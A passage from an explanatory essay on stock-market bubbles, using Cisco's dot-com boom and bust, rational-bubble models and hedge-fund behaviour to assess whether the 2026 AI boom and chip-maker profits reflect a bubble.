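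The same method shows how much growth Cisco's buyers needed. Cisco had never paid a dividend. For its shares to return 10% a year until 2010 and trade at 20 times earnings then, earnings per share had to grow by 40% a year for ten years. With the same profit margin and number of shares, Cisco would have needed sales of over $500 billion in 2010, more than Walmart's.

In August 2000, Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, said he saw no slowdown and thought the shift of business to the internet was accelerating. Cisco's quarterly sales peaked at $6.75 billion in the three months to January 2001, then fell 30% in a single quarter. Mould (2025) explains in *Is 2025 more bubbly than 1999?* that Cisco's customers had built too much network capacity and cut their spending, and that some of them went bankrupt. Cisco had ordered parts based on its own forecasts, and it took a $2.25 billion charge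 for inventory it no longer expected to use. It reported a loss of $1.0 billion for the year (Cisco, 2001).

By April 2001 Cisco's shares had closed as low as $13.62. *Cisco's Peak* (Elfenbein, 2006) gives their lowest price as $8.12, in October 2002, when the company was worth about $60 billion (Fortune, 2026). But Cisco was already profitable again. It had earned $0.25 a share in the year to July 2002, and it reported $0.89 a share four years later (Cisco, 2006). When Elfenbein wrote in August 2006, earnings per share were about two and a half times their 2000 level, but the shares were still 75% below their price around the peak.

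Cisco's shares closed at $80.25 on December 10, 2025, passing their old record for the first time, almost 26 years after it was set (Gulzar, 2025, *Cisco Systems, Inc. (CSCO) Shares Hit a record high*, citing Bloomberg). A month earlier, Mould wrote that Cisco had delivered the long-term growth that investors hoped for in 2000.

### Earnings growth and the multiple

A share's price equals its earnings per share multiplied by its price-to-earnings ratio, so any change in the price comes from a change in one or both. The earnings below are for the financial years ending in July 2000, July 2002 and July 2025.

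| | Share price | Earnings per share | P/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | $80.06 | $0.36 | 222 |
| October 2002 | $8.12 | $0.25 | 32 |
| December 2025 | $80.25 | $2.55 | 31 |

Between 2000 and 2002, earnings per share fell by 31% and the multiple fell by 85%. If investors had still paid 222 times earnings in 2002, the lower earnings would have reduced the price to about $56. If only the multiple had fallen, the price would have been about $12. So most of the loss came from the decline in what investors would pay for each dollar of profit.

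From Cisco's share-price low in October 2002 to December 2025, its earnings per share grew tenfold while its price-to-earnings multiple hardly changed. The share price rose 10.4% a year before dividends. Cisco in October 2002 therefore belongs beside Apple in the grid, even though its profits were lower then than at the peak.

Someone who bought at the peak owned the same company through the same recovery. Over the whole period, earnings per share grew about sevenfold, or 8% a year, but the price-to-earnings multiple fell to about a seventh of what it had been, so the share price ended almost where it started.

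Earnings per share are the right measure here because Cisco bought back so many of its own shares. Cisco reported a net profit of $10.2 billion for the 2025 financial year, 3.8 times its profit in 2000 (Cisco, 2026). Over the same period the number of shares fell from 7.4 billion to 4.0 billion, so earnings per share grew almost twice as much as total profit. Cisco's *Annual Report 2013* (2013) shows a profit of $10.0 billion, or $1.86 a share. Twelve years later total profit was almost the same, but earnings per share had risen by 37%.

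A company pays for buybacks with cash that it could have paid out as dividends or invested. Buybacks also explain why, in December 2025, Cisco as a whole was still worth roughly $250 billion less than at its peak, even though its share price had returned to its old high.

Someone who bought Cisco at its 2000 peak had made a small gain by 2025 because the company began paying dividends in 2011. But US consumer prices nearly doubled over that period, so the buyer probably lost money after inflation. Vlastelica and Reinicke (2025), in *Cisco Shares Finally Top Dot-Com Record After More Than 25 Years*, attribute the new record largely to a surge in AI spending, so the 2025 share price may also turn out to be too high.

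These figures also allow a rough estimate of what a Cisco share was worth in March 2000, using Jeremy Siegel's idea of judging an old price by what shareholders later received. At a required return of 10%, the December 2025 price of $80.25 was worth about $7 in March 2000, and the dividends paid in between add less than $3. An investor who had known the future would have paid no more than $10 for a share that cost $80. Without that knowledge, a hopeful investor could reasonably have paid more than $10. But to justify $80, Cisco would have had to grow far faster than it did, even though it became much larger and more profitable.

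### What profits do protect against

Powell's distinction still matters to investors, because existing profits narrow the range of plausible values. If a company earns $1 a share and analysts expect its earnings to grow between 5% and 15% a year for five years, it is worth between $16 and $25 under the same assumptions as before. If a second company earns nothing now and analysts think it could earn between $0 and $4 a share in five years, it could be worth anything from nothing to about $50.

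A price of $46 is within the range for the second company and far above the range for the first. Profits therefore make it easier both to show that a price is too high and to defend one that is not. Anyone in 2000 could work out that Cisco's earnings had to grow 40% a year to justify its price, and compare that rate with the record of other large companies. Nobody could do the same for Pets.com, because it had no earnings.

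Lasting profits also limit how far a price should fall. A company that never grows and pays out all its earnings is worth ten times those earnings to an investor who requires 10% a year. If growth stops but profits stay level, a share that cost 20 times earnings should lose half its value. One that cost 46 times earnings should lose 78%, and one that cost 222 times should lose 95%. For a company without profits, the only such limit is what its assets would sell for.

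Profits therefore give shareholders less protection when the multiple is higher. Mould makes the same point about Cisco, whose high valuation left its shareholders with little protection once growth slowed. When he wrote, in November 2025, Nvidia's shares cost 45 times the earnings that analysts expected for the financial year ending in January 2026, and 31 times those expected for the year after. That was far below Cisco's multiple, but if Nvidia's profits had reached the second forecast and then stopped growing, the same calculation implies that its shares would have fallen by about two-thirds. The calculation also assumes that profits last, and a supplier's profits may fall once its customers' spending spree ends.

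Profitable companies are also less likely to go bankrupt. At the end of July 2000, Cisco had $5.5 billion in cash and short-term investments, $13.7 billion in longer-term investments, and no bank loans or bonds on its balance sheet. That was more than enough to absorb its $1.0 billion loss in 2001, and some of its costs that year were accounting charges for past acquisitions, which required no new cash. Its shareholders lost 90%, but they still owned part of a company whose earnings per share were about to grow tenfold, while Pets.com's shareholders had nothing left to recover.

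The difference is largest for patient investors who did not borrow. A shareholder who has to sell at the bottom, to repay a loan or cover living expenses, gets no benefit from a recovery that takes 23 years, so a 90% loss in a sound company is nearly as bad for them as a bankruptcy.

Powell's description of the highly valued companies also fits less well than it did in October 2025. SpaceX, which builds rockets and develops AI, went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.2 trillion, and Sherwood News reports that it had yet to make a profit. OpenAI is still losing money. Unlike Nvidia's investors, investors in these companies have no current earnings to limit their losses if growth disappoints.

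## How investors can earn high returns while a bubble lasts

A shareholder's return to date depends on today's price, so an inflated price also inflates the return. Cisco's gain of about 4,000% by March 2000 therefore did not show that its price was fair. Still, an investor who sold halfway up because they thought the price was absurd missed much of the gain.

Investors may have good reasons to own a share they believe is overpriced. Its price may rise fast enough to compensate them for the risk of a crash, or they may expect to sell before most others do.

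### The rational bubble

Split the price of a share into its fundamental value and a bubble, so that *P* = *F* + *B*. If investors require a return *r*, and the share pays no dividend for now, today's price must equal next year's expected price discounted by one year:

*P*(today) = expected *P*(next year) ÷ (1 + *r*)

Fundamental value follows the same rule, because someone waiting for future cash must also earn *r*. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

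*B*(today) = expected *B*(next year) ÷ (1 + *r*)

Dividends would appear in both equations and cancel out. The bubble must therefore grow by *r* a year on average, or nobody would pay for it.

Brunnermeier describes how, in 1982, the economists Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson added the risk of a crash. Each year the bubble survives with probability *q* and otherwise vanishes. It must still grow at the required return *r* on average, so it must grow by a factor of (1 + *r*) ÷ *q* in each year it survives. If the required return is 8% and the yearly chance of bursting is 20%, the bubble grows 35% a year while it lasts (1.08 ÷ 0.80 = 1.35). Its chance of lasting three years is about 51% (0.8³).

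Suppose a share has a fundamental value of $100 and sells for $150:

| Year | Fundamental value | Bubble | Price | Return if the bubble survives the year | Return if it bursts that year | Chance of surviving this long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $50 | $150 | – | – | 100% |
| 1 | $108 | $68 | $176 | 17% | −28% | 80% |
| 2 | $117 | $91 | $208 | 18% | −34% | 64% |
| 3 | $126 | $123 | $249 | 20% | −39% | 51% |

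Someone who pays $150 has an 80% chance of owning a $175.50 share a year later and a 20% chance of owning a $108 one. The average is $162, 8% more than the buyer paid. Everyone in this market could know that the share's future cash payments are worth only $100 today, and buying it would still be a fair bet. Engsted was thinking of bubbles like this when he objected to Fama's test.

After three years without a crash, the owners have earned 18% a year on a share that costs almost twice its fundamental value. The lack of a crash is still some evidence against a bubble. If an observer initially thinks the price is equally likely to be sound or to contain a bubble with a 20% chance of bursting each year, three years without a crash should lower the observer's probability of a bubble from 50% to 34%, and ten years should lower it to about 10%.

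*Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, a survey published by Australia's central bank, notes that the chance of a bubble bursting could depend on its age or size. If the chance rises from 20% to 30%, the surviving bubble has to grow by 54% a year instead of 35%. A bubble that investors think is becoming more dangerous should therefore rise faster, which may be why the end of a boom is often so profitable. *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?* (Ren and Reinicke, 2026) reports that Michael Hartnett, a Bank of America strategist, warned against selling even if one suspects a bubble, because prices usually rise fastest in the last stretch. He looked at ten stock market bubbles since 1900, which gained 244% on average in just over two and a half years. Those figures measure the rise from the lowest price to the highest, though, and nobody knows the highest price until it has passed.

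### When economists can rule out a bubble

A rational bubble needs buyers who always expect another buyer, so it cannot exist in an asset with a known end date. Suppose a security will pay $100 in three years and nothing afterwards. Investors who require an 8% annual return will offer at most $92.59 a year before the payment. Because they know this, they will offer at most $85.73 a year earlier and $79.38 today. Economists call this reasoning backward induction.

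A limit on the bubble's size has a similar effect. A $1 trillion bubble growing at 35% a year would reach about $404 trillion if it survived for twenty years. It has about a 1% chance of surviving that long, but its average size across all outcomes, including crashes, still grows at 8% a year. If the economy grows more slowly than that, the average must eventually exceed everyone's wealth. A rational bubble also can't start in a share that doesn't already have one. If the bubble is zero today, its expected size next year is zero too. Share prices can't fall below zero, which rules out a negative bubble, so the bubble must be zero in every possible outcome. Brunnermeier concludes that the bubble has to be there from the first day of trading. This is hard to reconcile with the usual story, in which a boom starts soundly and turns into a bubble later.

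A different objection is that rational traders may refuse to buy shares at bubble prices. Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, imagines a seminar speaker who offers to bet that a proposition is true. Only a listener who knows a counterexample would accept, so the speaker should withdraw the offer as soon as anyone does. Likewise, if all traders start with the same beliefs, reason perfectly and have no other motive for trading, an offer to sell shares at a high price is a reason not to buy them.

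Tirole's second example shows what goes wrong when traders look only one year ahead. A share pays $1 a year, and two traders value a dollar next year at 50 cents today, so the share is worth $1. They sell it back and forth at $2, $3, $5 and $9 in successive years. Each purchase looks fair. The buyer at $2, for example, expects a $1 dividend and $3 from the next sale, which together are worth $2 today. But the first seller could take the $2 and leave, and the other trader could break even by leaving after the next sale. These plans are worth $2 in total, while the share's dividends are worth only $1, so one of the traders must end up, in Tirole's words, "getting stuck with a hot potato".

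The argument fails if new buyers keep arriving forever, as when each generation sells to the next, or if some traders are irrational or hold different beliefs. Tirole himself thought that stamps, paintings and diamonds consistently sell for more than their fundamental value.

Real people also reason backward less reliably than the theory requires. In the 1988 laboratory experiment, everybody knew that trading would end after 15 periods, yet prices still rose above value. One explanation was that each trader hoped to resell to someone more foolish. But Brunnermeier reports that bubbles also appeared in 2001 when Lei, Noussair and Plott banned resale, so some of those buyers must have been making mistakes.

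### Waiting for other people to sell

If some investors overpay for shares, better-informed investors should be able to profit by selling to them or by selling short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Proponents of efficient markets expect these trades to bring the price down. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) explains why informed investors might wait to sell.

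"Bubbles and Crashes" (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models a share price that rises quickly, at first for good reasons. Eventually those reasons run out, but enthusiastic investors keep buying and the price keeps rising just as fast. Professional investors discover one after another that the reasons have run out, and none knows whether they are among the first or the last to find out. The enthusiasts can absorb some selling, so the price collapses only when a large enough share of the professionals has sold.

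A professional who sells early gives up further gains, and one who sells late suffers the crash. Suppose the price is rising 30 percentage points a year faster than the required return, and half of it is bubble. Staying for another month earns an extra 2.5%. If the chance of a crash that month is 5%, the expected loss is 5% of one half, which is also 2.5%. The professional should therefore stay while the risk is below 5% a month and sell once it is above. In general, the rule is to sell when

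chance of a crash per year > (*g* − *r*) ÷ *b*

where *g* is the growth of the price and *b* is the bubble's share of it. In Blanchard and Watson's bubble, the extra growth always exactly matches the risk. Here it exceeds the risk at first, so the professionals actively prefer to own a share they know is overpriced.

All of them use the same rule, and Abreu and Brunnermeier work out when the crash must come. The bubble's share of the price at that point is

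*b* = (*g* − *r*) × (1 − e^(−*hk*/*m*)) × *m*

where *h* is the number of years until every professional has noticed, *k* is the share of them who must sell to cause a crash, and *m* is how long, on average, investors expected the justified growth to last. Take a gap of 30 points between *g* and *r*, four years for everyone to notice, a crash once half have sold, and an expected ten years of justified growth. The bubble then makes up 54% of the price when it bursts, about 2.6 years after it began. Each professional waits about seven months between noticing the bubble and selling. If the required return is 8%, the price rises 26% in those months, against the 5% that the professional required. Those who noticed in the first two years get out, and the others are caught.

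Abreu and Brunnermeier also assume that every bubble has a maximum age. This would normally prevent bubbles, because investors could count back from the last possible day, but in their model nobody knows when the bubble started. In the example, half of the professionals know about the bubble after two years, which is enough to end it if they all sell. It would take four years until half of them knew that half of them knew, and the price collapses before then.

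Unexpected news can solve the coordination problem even if it is unrelated to the company, because everyone who sees it can sell at the same moment. If too few sell to burst the bubble, it becomes stronger for a while, because the sellers learn that fewer people had noticed it than they feared and buy their shares back. A sharp fall followed by a quick recovery is therefore weak evidence that a price is sound.

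The model takes the enthusiasts' behavior as given. Its crash happens in an instant, but Brunnermeier points out that real bubbles seem to deflate over weeks or months. The model's main prediction, that well-informed investors will own overpriced shares and sell them before less informed investors do, is easier to check.

### Hedge funds in the technology bubble

Hedge funds are a good test because they employ skilled professionals and, unlike most funds, can bet on falling prices. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, studied 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. They took the names from lists published before the period began, so that later success did not affect who was included. They identified the managers' shareholdings from the quarterly reports that large US investors must file with the regulator.

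Many internet companies had no earnings, so the researchers could not use price-to-earnings ratios to find the most overpriced shares. Instead, they ranked Nasdaq shares by price relative to sales and took the top fifth. These shares quadrupled in value in about two years, then lost more than half of their gains by the end of 2000.

The hedge funds mostly bought these technology shares. In March 2000, when the Nasdaq peaked, the shares made up 31% of the funds' stock holdings, compared with 21% of the whole US market. Some managers had expected a crash in the spring of 1999, and the funds had cut back. Then, within one quarter, they raised the proportion of technology in their holdings from 16% to 29%, while its proportion of the market rose from 14% to 17%. Over the next five months, the technology group almost doubled in price.

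The quarterly reports leave out short positions, which might have offset these purchases. To check, Brunnermeier and Nagel compared the funds' monthly returns with those of the market and of technology shares. The returns of the five largest managers' funds moved as if 49% of their net investment in shares was in technology. Only funds that specialized in short selling had negative exposure to technology, and they held about 0.3% of hedge fund assets.

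The managers also timed individual shares fairly well. On average, they owned 0.54% of a technology company one quarter before its share price peaked and 0.40% at the end of the peak quarter. Their stakes kept shrinking afterwards. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings each quarter beat similar shares by about 4.5% over the following quarter. Copying their other holdings gave no clear advantage, so the managers seem to have understood something particular about technology shares.

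That result covers only twelve quarters and falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Brunnermeier and Nagel call their work closer to a clinical study than a formal test. The funds owned about 0.3% of all US shares, so the data can't show that they drove prices up. The funds also didn't exit together at the peak, since they were still overweight in technology in March 2000.

*Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) covers more kinds of investor, and its findings on the end of the bubble fit the model better. Hedge funds were the most aggressive institutional buyers until March 2000. Many kinds of institutions then sold, while individuals bought faster than before. But not every professional knowingly rode the bubble. In *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles*, Greenwood and Nagel found that younger mutual fund managers, unlike older ones, chased rising technology shares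 near the peak.

### The cost of being early

The hedge fund manager Julian Robertson of Tiger Management refused to pay the high prices of internet shares and sold almost all of his technology shares in 1999. He was right about the prices, but his clients withdrew about 25% of the assets of one of his main funds in the last three months of that year. In March 2000 he announced that he was closing the fund, just as technology prices began to fall.

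Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran money for George Soros, bet on a crash in early 1999 and lost money. His firm then raised its technology holdings from under 20% to about 60% in one quarter. This worked until the spring of 2000, when he took heavy losses and resigned. Abreu and Brunnermeier quote his explanation, which refers to the nine innings of a normal baseball game: "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth."

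The danger of reentering is much older. Isaac Newton made £3,500 on South Sea shares in 1720, sold, bought again and lost £20,000.

A short seller has less room for error than an investor who stays away. Someone who shorts the $150 share in the table is down $99 if the bubble survives three years, and lenders may demand more cash before then. If the bubble bursts in the fourth year, the price falls to $136 and the short seller makes $14, minus the cost of borrowing the share. An investor who sold the share at $150 and earned 8% a year elsewhere would have $204.

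### When an early call is wrong

Furman called Tesla a bubble in April 2017, when the company had just passed General Motors in market value, reaching $51 billion (Murray, 2017, *Tesla Investors Party Like It's 1999*). Tesla was "deeply indebted" (Lashinsky, 2017, *Tesla Better Keep An Eye on the Rearview Mirror*), was losing money and made fewer than 100,000 cars a year. Furman told Krugman that the stock had since risen about 2,000%, so no future collapse could make his call correct.

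He is nearly right. A 2,000% rise multiplies the price by 21, which is a gain of about 37% a year. If buyers in 2017 required 10% a year, a share priced fairly then would have risen about 2.5-fold by now. Tesla's shares would have to fall by 88% to leave those buyers with only that return. Cisco's shares fell further than that, so such a fall is possible, but by then an investor who had followed Furman's advice would have missed almost ten years of gains.

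Comparing later prices with the price on the day of the call also avoids the common error of treating a fall from a later peak as proof that the call was right. A Bloomberg article in Fortune (2024) described Tesla's rise in 2017 as a mania and said the shares later tumbled "back to earth". In TheMoneyIllusion's *About that 2017 Tesla bubble* (2024), the economist Scott Sumner mocked the idea that people who bought in 2017 deserved sympathy. Sumner is right, because Tesla's shares had fallen from a later and much higher peak, which is little evidence that the 2017 price was too high. Likewise, someone who called Cisco a bubble at the end of 1994, when its shares cost about $2, was still wrong at the bottom of the crash, when they cost $8.12.

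Even a perfect forecaster of bubbles will often seem wrong. In Blanchard and Watson's example, the share is assumed to be overpriced, yet its price keeps rising for three years in 51% of cases. A single call, whether it succeeds or fails, is therefore weak evidence about a forecaster's skill.

Fama complains that people judge forecasters mainly by their successes. In an interview reproduced by the Mises Institute, he says, "People are always saying that prices are too high," and that those who turn out to be right are then anointed. WYPR (2013), a Baltimore public radio station, reported that Fama would be convinced if Shiller could predict the next ten bubbles. Shiller thought he probably could, if he lived long enough. Hartnett's list has ten bubbles in about 125 years, so the test could take another century. Ten correct calls would prove little if Fama picked the forecaster after seeing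 the results. If a thousand people each made ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing coins, about one of them would get all ten right.

A fair score would count all of a forecaster's predictions, including the times they saw no bubble. Otherwise, someone who predicts a crash every year will eventually be right. Each prediction needs a date, a deadline and a standard of comparison, such as the return on the whole market. It also needs a probability, because "probably a bubble" can't be marked right or wrong.

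Statisticians often judge such forecasts by the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The true chance that the example bubble bursts within three years is 49%. Over many such cases, a forecaster who always says 49% will average 0.25, one who always says 90% will average 0.42, and one who always says 0% will average 0.49. Confident forecasts in either direction therefore score much worse than a forecast close to 50%.

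This method works for predictions about returns, but not for claims about fundamental value, which nobody can observe.

Forecasters' own investments are another check on what they believe. Bernstein told Krugman he had sold part of his holdings in the sector and owned no SpaceX shares. Furman keeps nearly all his financial assets in a fund that owns shares in companies worldwide, which he said is implicitly a bet that AI is not a bubble.

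## When the profits themselves depend on the boom

A low price-to-earnings ratio usually counts as evidence against a bubble, but the ratio also looks low when profits are unusually high. Cisco traded at 222 times its earnings in March 2000. At the start of November 2026, an index of chip makers traded at about 12 times the earnings analysts expected, according to EconoTimes' *Chip Valuations Hit Multiyear Lows as Goldman Flags a Possible 2027 Peak* (2026).

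In an earnings bubble, profits are real but cannot last, because they depend on a temporary surge of spending. *One AI bubble has already burst* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the view of John Higgins, of the research firm Capital Economics, that technology valuations had already come down by March 2026 and that "the bubble actually may be in the earnings themselves". In Kiplinger's *Are We in an AI Earnings Bubble?*, the financial planner Kevin Webb contrasts an earnings bubble, in which prices and profits fall together, with the dot-com boom, when prices rose without profits and had to fall back into line with them.

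Suppose a supplier earns $72 billion a year and pays it all out, and its investors require a 10% return. If the profit stays at that level forever, the company is worth $720 billion, or 10 times earnings. If the profit lasts three years and then drops to $24 billion for good, the company is worth about $359 billion, or 5 times earnings. In the second case, someone who buys at 8 times earnings has paid 60% too much, though they may think the shares are a bargain.

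An earnings bubble is therefore also a price bubble if investors mistake temporary profits for lasting ones. If they foresee the fall in profits, the price can be right all along, and the low multiple reflects their forecast.

### Profit before any customer pays

Legitimate accounting can produce a burst of profit at the start of a building boom. Suppose cloud companies spend $120 billion a year on equipment that lasts six years, and their suppliers keep 60% of the price as profit, slightly more than Nvidia's net profit margin of 56%.

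When the equipment arrives, the suppliers record $120 billion of revenue, subtract $48 billion of costs and report a profit of $72 billion. The buyers record no cost yet, because they have only exchanged $120 billion of cash for $120 billion of equipment. They then deduct a sixth of the price, $20 billion, from their profit in each of the six years. So in the first year, the combined profit of buyers and suppliers rises by $52 billion, before counting any revenue from AI services.

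In the second year the suppliers earn another $72 billion, but the buyers now charge depreciation on two years' purchases. Every later year adds another $20 billion, until the buyers are charging as much as they spend (all figures in billions of dollars):

| Year | Suppliers' profit | Buyers' depreciation | Combined profit | Profit if one company did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 20 | +52 | −8 |
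| 2 | 72 | 40 | +32 | −16 |
| 3 | 72 | 60 | +12 | −24 |
| 4 | 72 | 80 | −8 | −32 |
| 5 | 72 | 100 | −28 | −40 |
| 6 | 72 | 120 | −48 | −48 |

By the sixth year, the spending that raised combined profit by $52 billion lowers it by $48 billion. The last column shows a single company that both makes and uses the equipment. A company cannot book a profit on sales to itself, so it would record each year's equipment at the $48 billion it cost to make, deduct $8 billion a year in depreciation for it, and report a loss from the start.

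The cash flows are consistent with the last column. Every year $48 billion leaves the two groups to pay for materials, factories and staff, which comes to $288 billion over six years. Yet the groups report a combined profit of $12 billion over that time. The $300 billion difference is the cost of equipment that the buyers still own and have yet to charge against profit.

If AI services earned $48 billion a year from paying customers, after running costs, combined profit in the sixth year would be zero. For combined profit to stay at $52 billion, the services would have to earn $100 billion a year.

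Growth in spending also postpones the losses. In the example, if buyers raised their spending by about 27% a year, combined profit would never turn negative, even with no customers. Actual spending has grown much faster. *全球芯片股较峰值回撤近四成，AI泡沫破了吗？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, puts the four largest cloud companies' planned capital expenditure for 2026 at $720–745 billion, nearly 80% more than in 2025. If spending in the example grew 80% every year, combined profit would settle at 24% of each year's spending.

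If the buyers stop buying after the sixth year, the suppliers' $72 billion disappears at once, but the buyers' charges shrink only gradually, to $100 billion in the seventh year and $80 billion in the eighth. The combined loss therefore rises from $48 billion to $100 billion before it starts to narrow.

The example overstates suppliers' profits, because much of the cost of a data center goes to builders and makers of electrical equipment, whose profit margins are far lower than Nvidia's. If suppliers kept only 30% of the spending as profit, combined profit would rise by $16 billion in the first year and turn negative in the second.

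A share index such as the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large US companies, adds buyers' and suppliers' profits together in this way. Klement (2026), an investment strategist, calculates in *Data-center reality check could slam brakes on AI earnings boom* that US corporate earnings were almost 60% above their long-term trend in August. The highest figure between 1945 and this boom was 44%. A return to trend would cut earnings by more than a third, but analysts expected them to grow by more than 27% over the following year. A trend line can't show whether profitability has risen permanently, and Klement accepts that AI might bring in enough revenue to justify the spending.

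### Suppliers that finance their customers

A supplier can also help pay for its own sales, which is called circular financing. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends the money on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and $6 billion of profit. It ends up with $4 billion less cash, plus shares in the lab that it records at $10 billion.

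In effect, the chip maker has swapped chips for shares in the lab. If the shares are worth $10 billion, the profit is as good as any other. If the lab fails, the chip maker has to write off the shares and loses $4 billion on the deal overall. Until then, the accounts look the same in both cases.

Kiplinger gives the example of Nvidia, which invested billions of dollars in Nebius, a data center operator that buys Nvidia's chips. Webb objects that investors can't tell how much of Nvidia's revenue would exist without Nvidia's own money.

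The most often quoted figures on this come from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. Its *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes chip makers and hyperscalers that buy stakes in AI labs or smaller data center operators, which in turn promise to buy chips or computing power for years ahead. One chart separates these circular deals from arm's-length ones, in which the seller has no stake in the buyer.

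That chart covers multi-year purchase commitments that companies had announced by April 2026, many of them made by the labs. It doesn't measure 2025 revenue, so it doesn't support Klement's reading that circular deals accounted for more than half of hyperscalers' revenue and almost all of chip makers' revenue that year.

In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia made 56% of its data center sales to hyperscalers, which pay mainly with borrowed money and cash from their other businesses. But the hyperscalers buy some of those chips to serve labs they partly own, so part of Nvidia's revenue depends indirectly on circular deals.

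The promises are also less firm than ordinary orders. BIS warns that companies disclose little about the terms, and that leases on data centers built by third parties often include exit clauses. A supplier is safer with a customer that has its own income, such as Anthropic, which pays for much of its computing power with revenue from its users. A customer that relies on new investment for most of its spending can keep paying only while investors keep funding it.

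### How long a chip lasts

Critics accuse hyperscalers of raising their profits by assuming that servers and networking equipment last too long. According to Kiplinger, these critics say the companies extended the assumed life from three or four years to five or six.

If the buyers in the example had assumed a three-year life, the first-year gain in combined profit would have been $32 billion instead of $52 billion, and the loss would have reached $48 billion in the third year instead of the sixth. From the sixth year on, the two assumptions give the same result, because buyers who spend the same amount every year eventually charge that amount each year, and assuming a longer life only delays this.

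But when spending grows quickly, the delay never ends. At 80% growth, combined profit is 24% of spending with a six-year life and minus 2% with a three-year life.

Nvidia rejects the accusation and says its customers depreciate its processors over four to six years, "based on real-world longevity and utilization patterns". Even within that range, profits vary widely. With a four-year life, combined profit in the fast-growing example would be 9% of spending, well under half the six-year figure.

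For a chip to have a useful life of six years, it must still work and also earn more than its electricity and upkeep cost once better chips are available. Nvidia has just begun shipping a new generation called Vera Rubin. Customers still use old chips during a shortage, but in a slump those chips would probably be the first to stand idle. Six years could therefore be a fair assumption while the boom continues but too long once it ends. In that case, buyers would have to write off the remaining value of their old chips just as their suppliers lost orders.

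### Gains on stakes in AI labs

A company that owns part of an AI lab can also report a profit when other investors value the lab more highly. Suppose it pays $5 billion for a stake, and a year later the lab sells new shares at four times the price. The company may report a gain of $15 billion, although it has received no cash. An investor who values the company at 20 times its net profit, without noticing where the gain came from, will value it $300 billion higher because of a stake worth $20 billion.

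Amazon's gain on its investment in Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 is an example of profit that depends on the boom. Operating profit leaves out such gains, so it is a better guide than net profit to a company's own business.

The effect on Nvidia is smaller but visible. Its operating profit rose 22% between the second and third quarters of its financial year, but its net profit rose only 9%. Unlike operating profit, net profit counts tax, interest and changes in the value of investments, which together reduced profit by $4.0 billion in the second quarter and $12.2 billion in the third. Since they lowered profit both times, investment gains can't explain most of what Nvidia earns. Its profits depend much more on whether customers keep buying chips.

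### Why chip makers look cheapest near the top

Makers of long-lived equipment can lose orders even when nobody uses the equipment less. After six years, the buyers in the example own equipment that cost $720 billion and must spend $120 billion a year replacing what wears out. If they want 10% more capacity, they must buy another $72 billion of equipment, so orders rise by 60%, to $192 billion. If demand for computing then stops growing, orders fall back to $120 billion the next year, and the suppliers lose more than a third of their revenue.

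This is one reason that chip making, like shipbuilding and steel, is a cyclical business. Suppose a chip maker earns $10 a share in a boom and $2 in a slump, for an average of $6, and investors value it at ten times that average. At $60, the shares cost 6 times earnings in the boom and 30 times in the slump. Real share prices also rise and fall with the cycle, but usually by less than earnings, because most of a share's value comes from profits in later years. A cyclical company's price-to-earnings ratio therefore tends to be lowest when its profits are near their peak.

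钛媒体 applies this argument to Nvidia, whose shares traded at only about 14 times earnings in November 2026, according to the investor Josh Brown. Brown warned that results just 5% below expectations could cut the price by 40%. But a low multiple does not prove a peak, as Apple's rise after April 2013 shows.

### The fall in chip shares

Chip shares fell well before the rest of the market in 2026. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks US-listed chip companies, peaked at 14,634 on June 22. By mid-November it had lost almost 40%, as 钛媒体 reports. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite did not peak until October 6.

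Investors had begun to separate suppliers from buyers by then. On September 14, Nvidia fell more than 3% while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) explains that some companies need AI spending to continue, while others could raise their profits by cutting it. In October, chip shares fell for eight trading days in a row, their longest losing streak since 2008 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell 8 Days in a Row*). Buyers' shares also fell later that month. Alphabet lost 12.6% on October 29, its worst day since it went public, after it reported that capital expenditure had more than doubled and free cash flow had turned negative.

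The biggest one-day fall came on November 5, when the chip index dropped 12.25%, the most since March 2020, and Nvidia lost 9.3%, or about $447 billion of market value. Two days earlier, the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and local voters had sided against data centers on 40 of 41 ballot measures. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) also mentions worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. It cites a UBS estimate that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US data center capacity expected in 2028.

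Nvidia then had troubles of its own. *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (Ehsan, 2026) lists a board investigation involving chief executive Jensen Huang, a report that billions of dollars' worth of the company's chips had reached China, and high inflation figures. Huang resigned before the company announced its results on November 17.

Those results beat analysts' predictions. Revenue was $115.8 billion against an expected $109 billion, and net profit was $65.3 billion against about $60.7 billion. *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Nvidia also raised its sales target for its 2028 financial year, which begins in early 2027. The company forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, above the $125 billion analysts had expected.

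That forecast is weaker than it looks. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Forecasts $130 Billion in Fourth-Quarter Revenue, Plus or Minus 3%* (2026) notes that the quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would grow by only about 4%, down from 20% the quarter before. Nvidia usually forecasts cautiously, and it beat the midpoint of its previous forecast by 7%. If it does so again, weekly revenue will grow by about 12%, still a clear slowdown.

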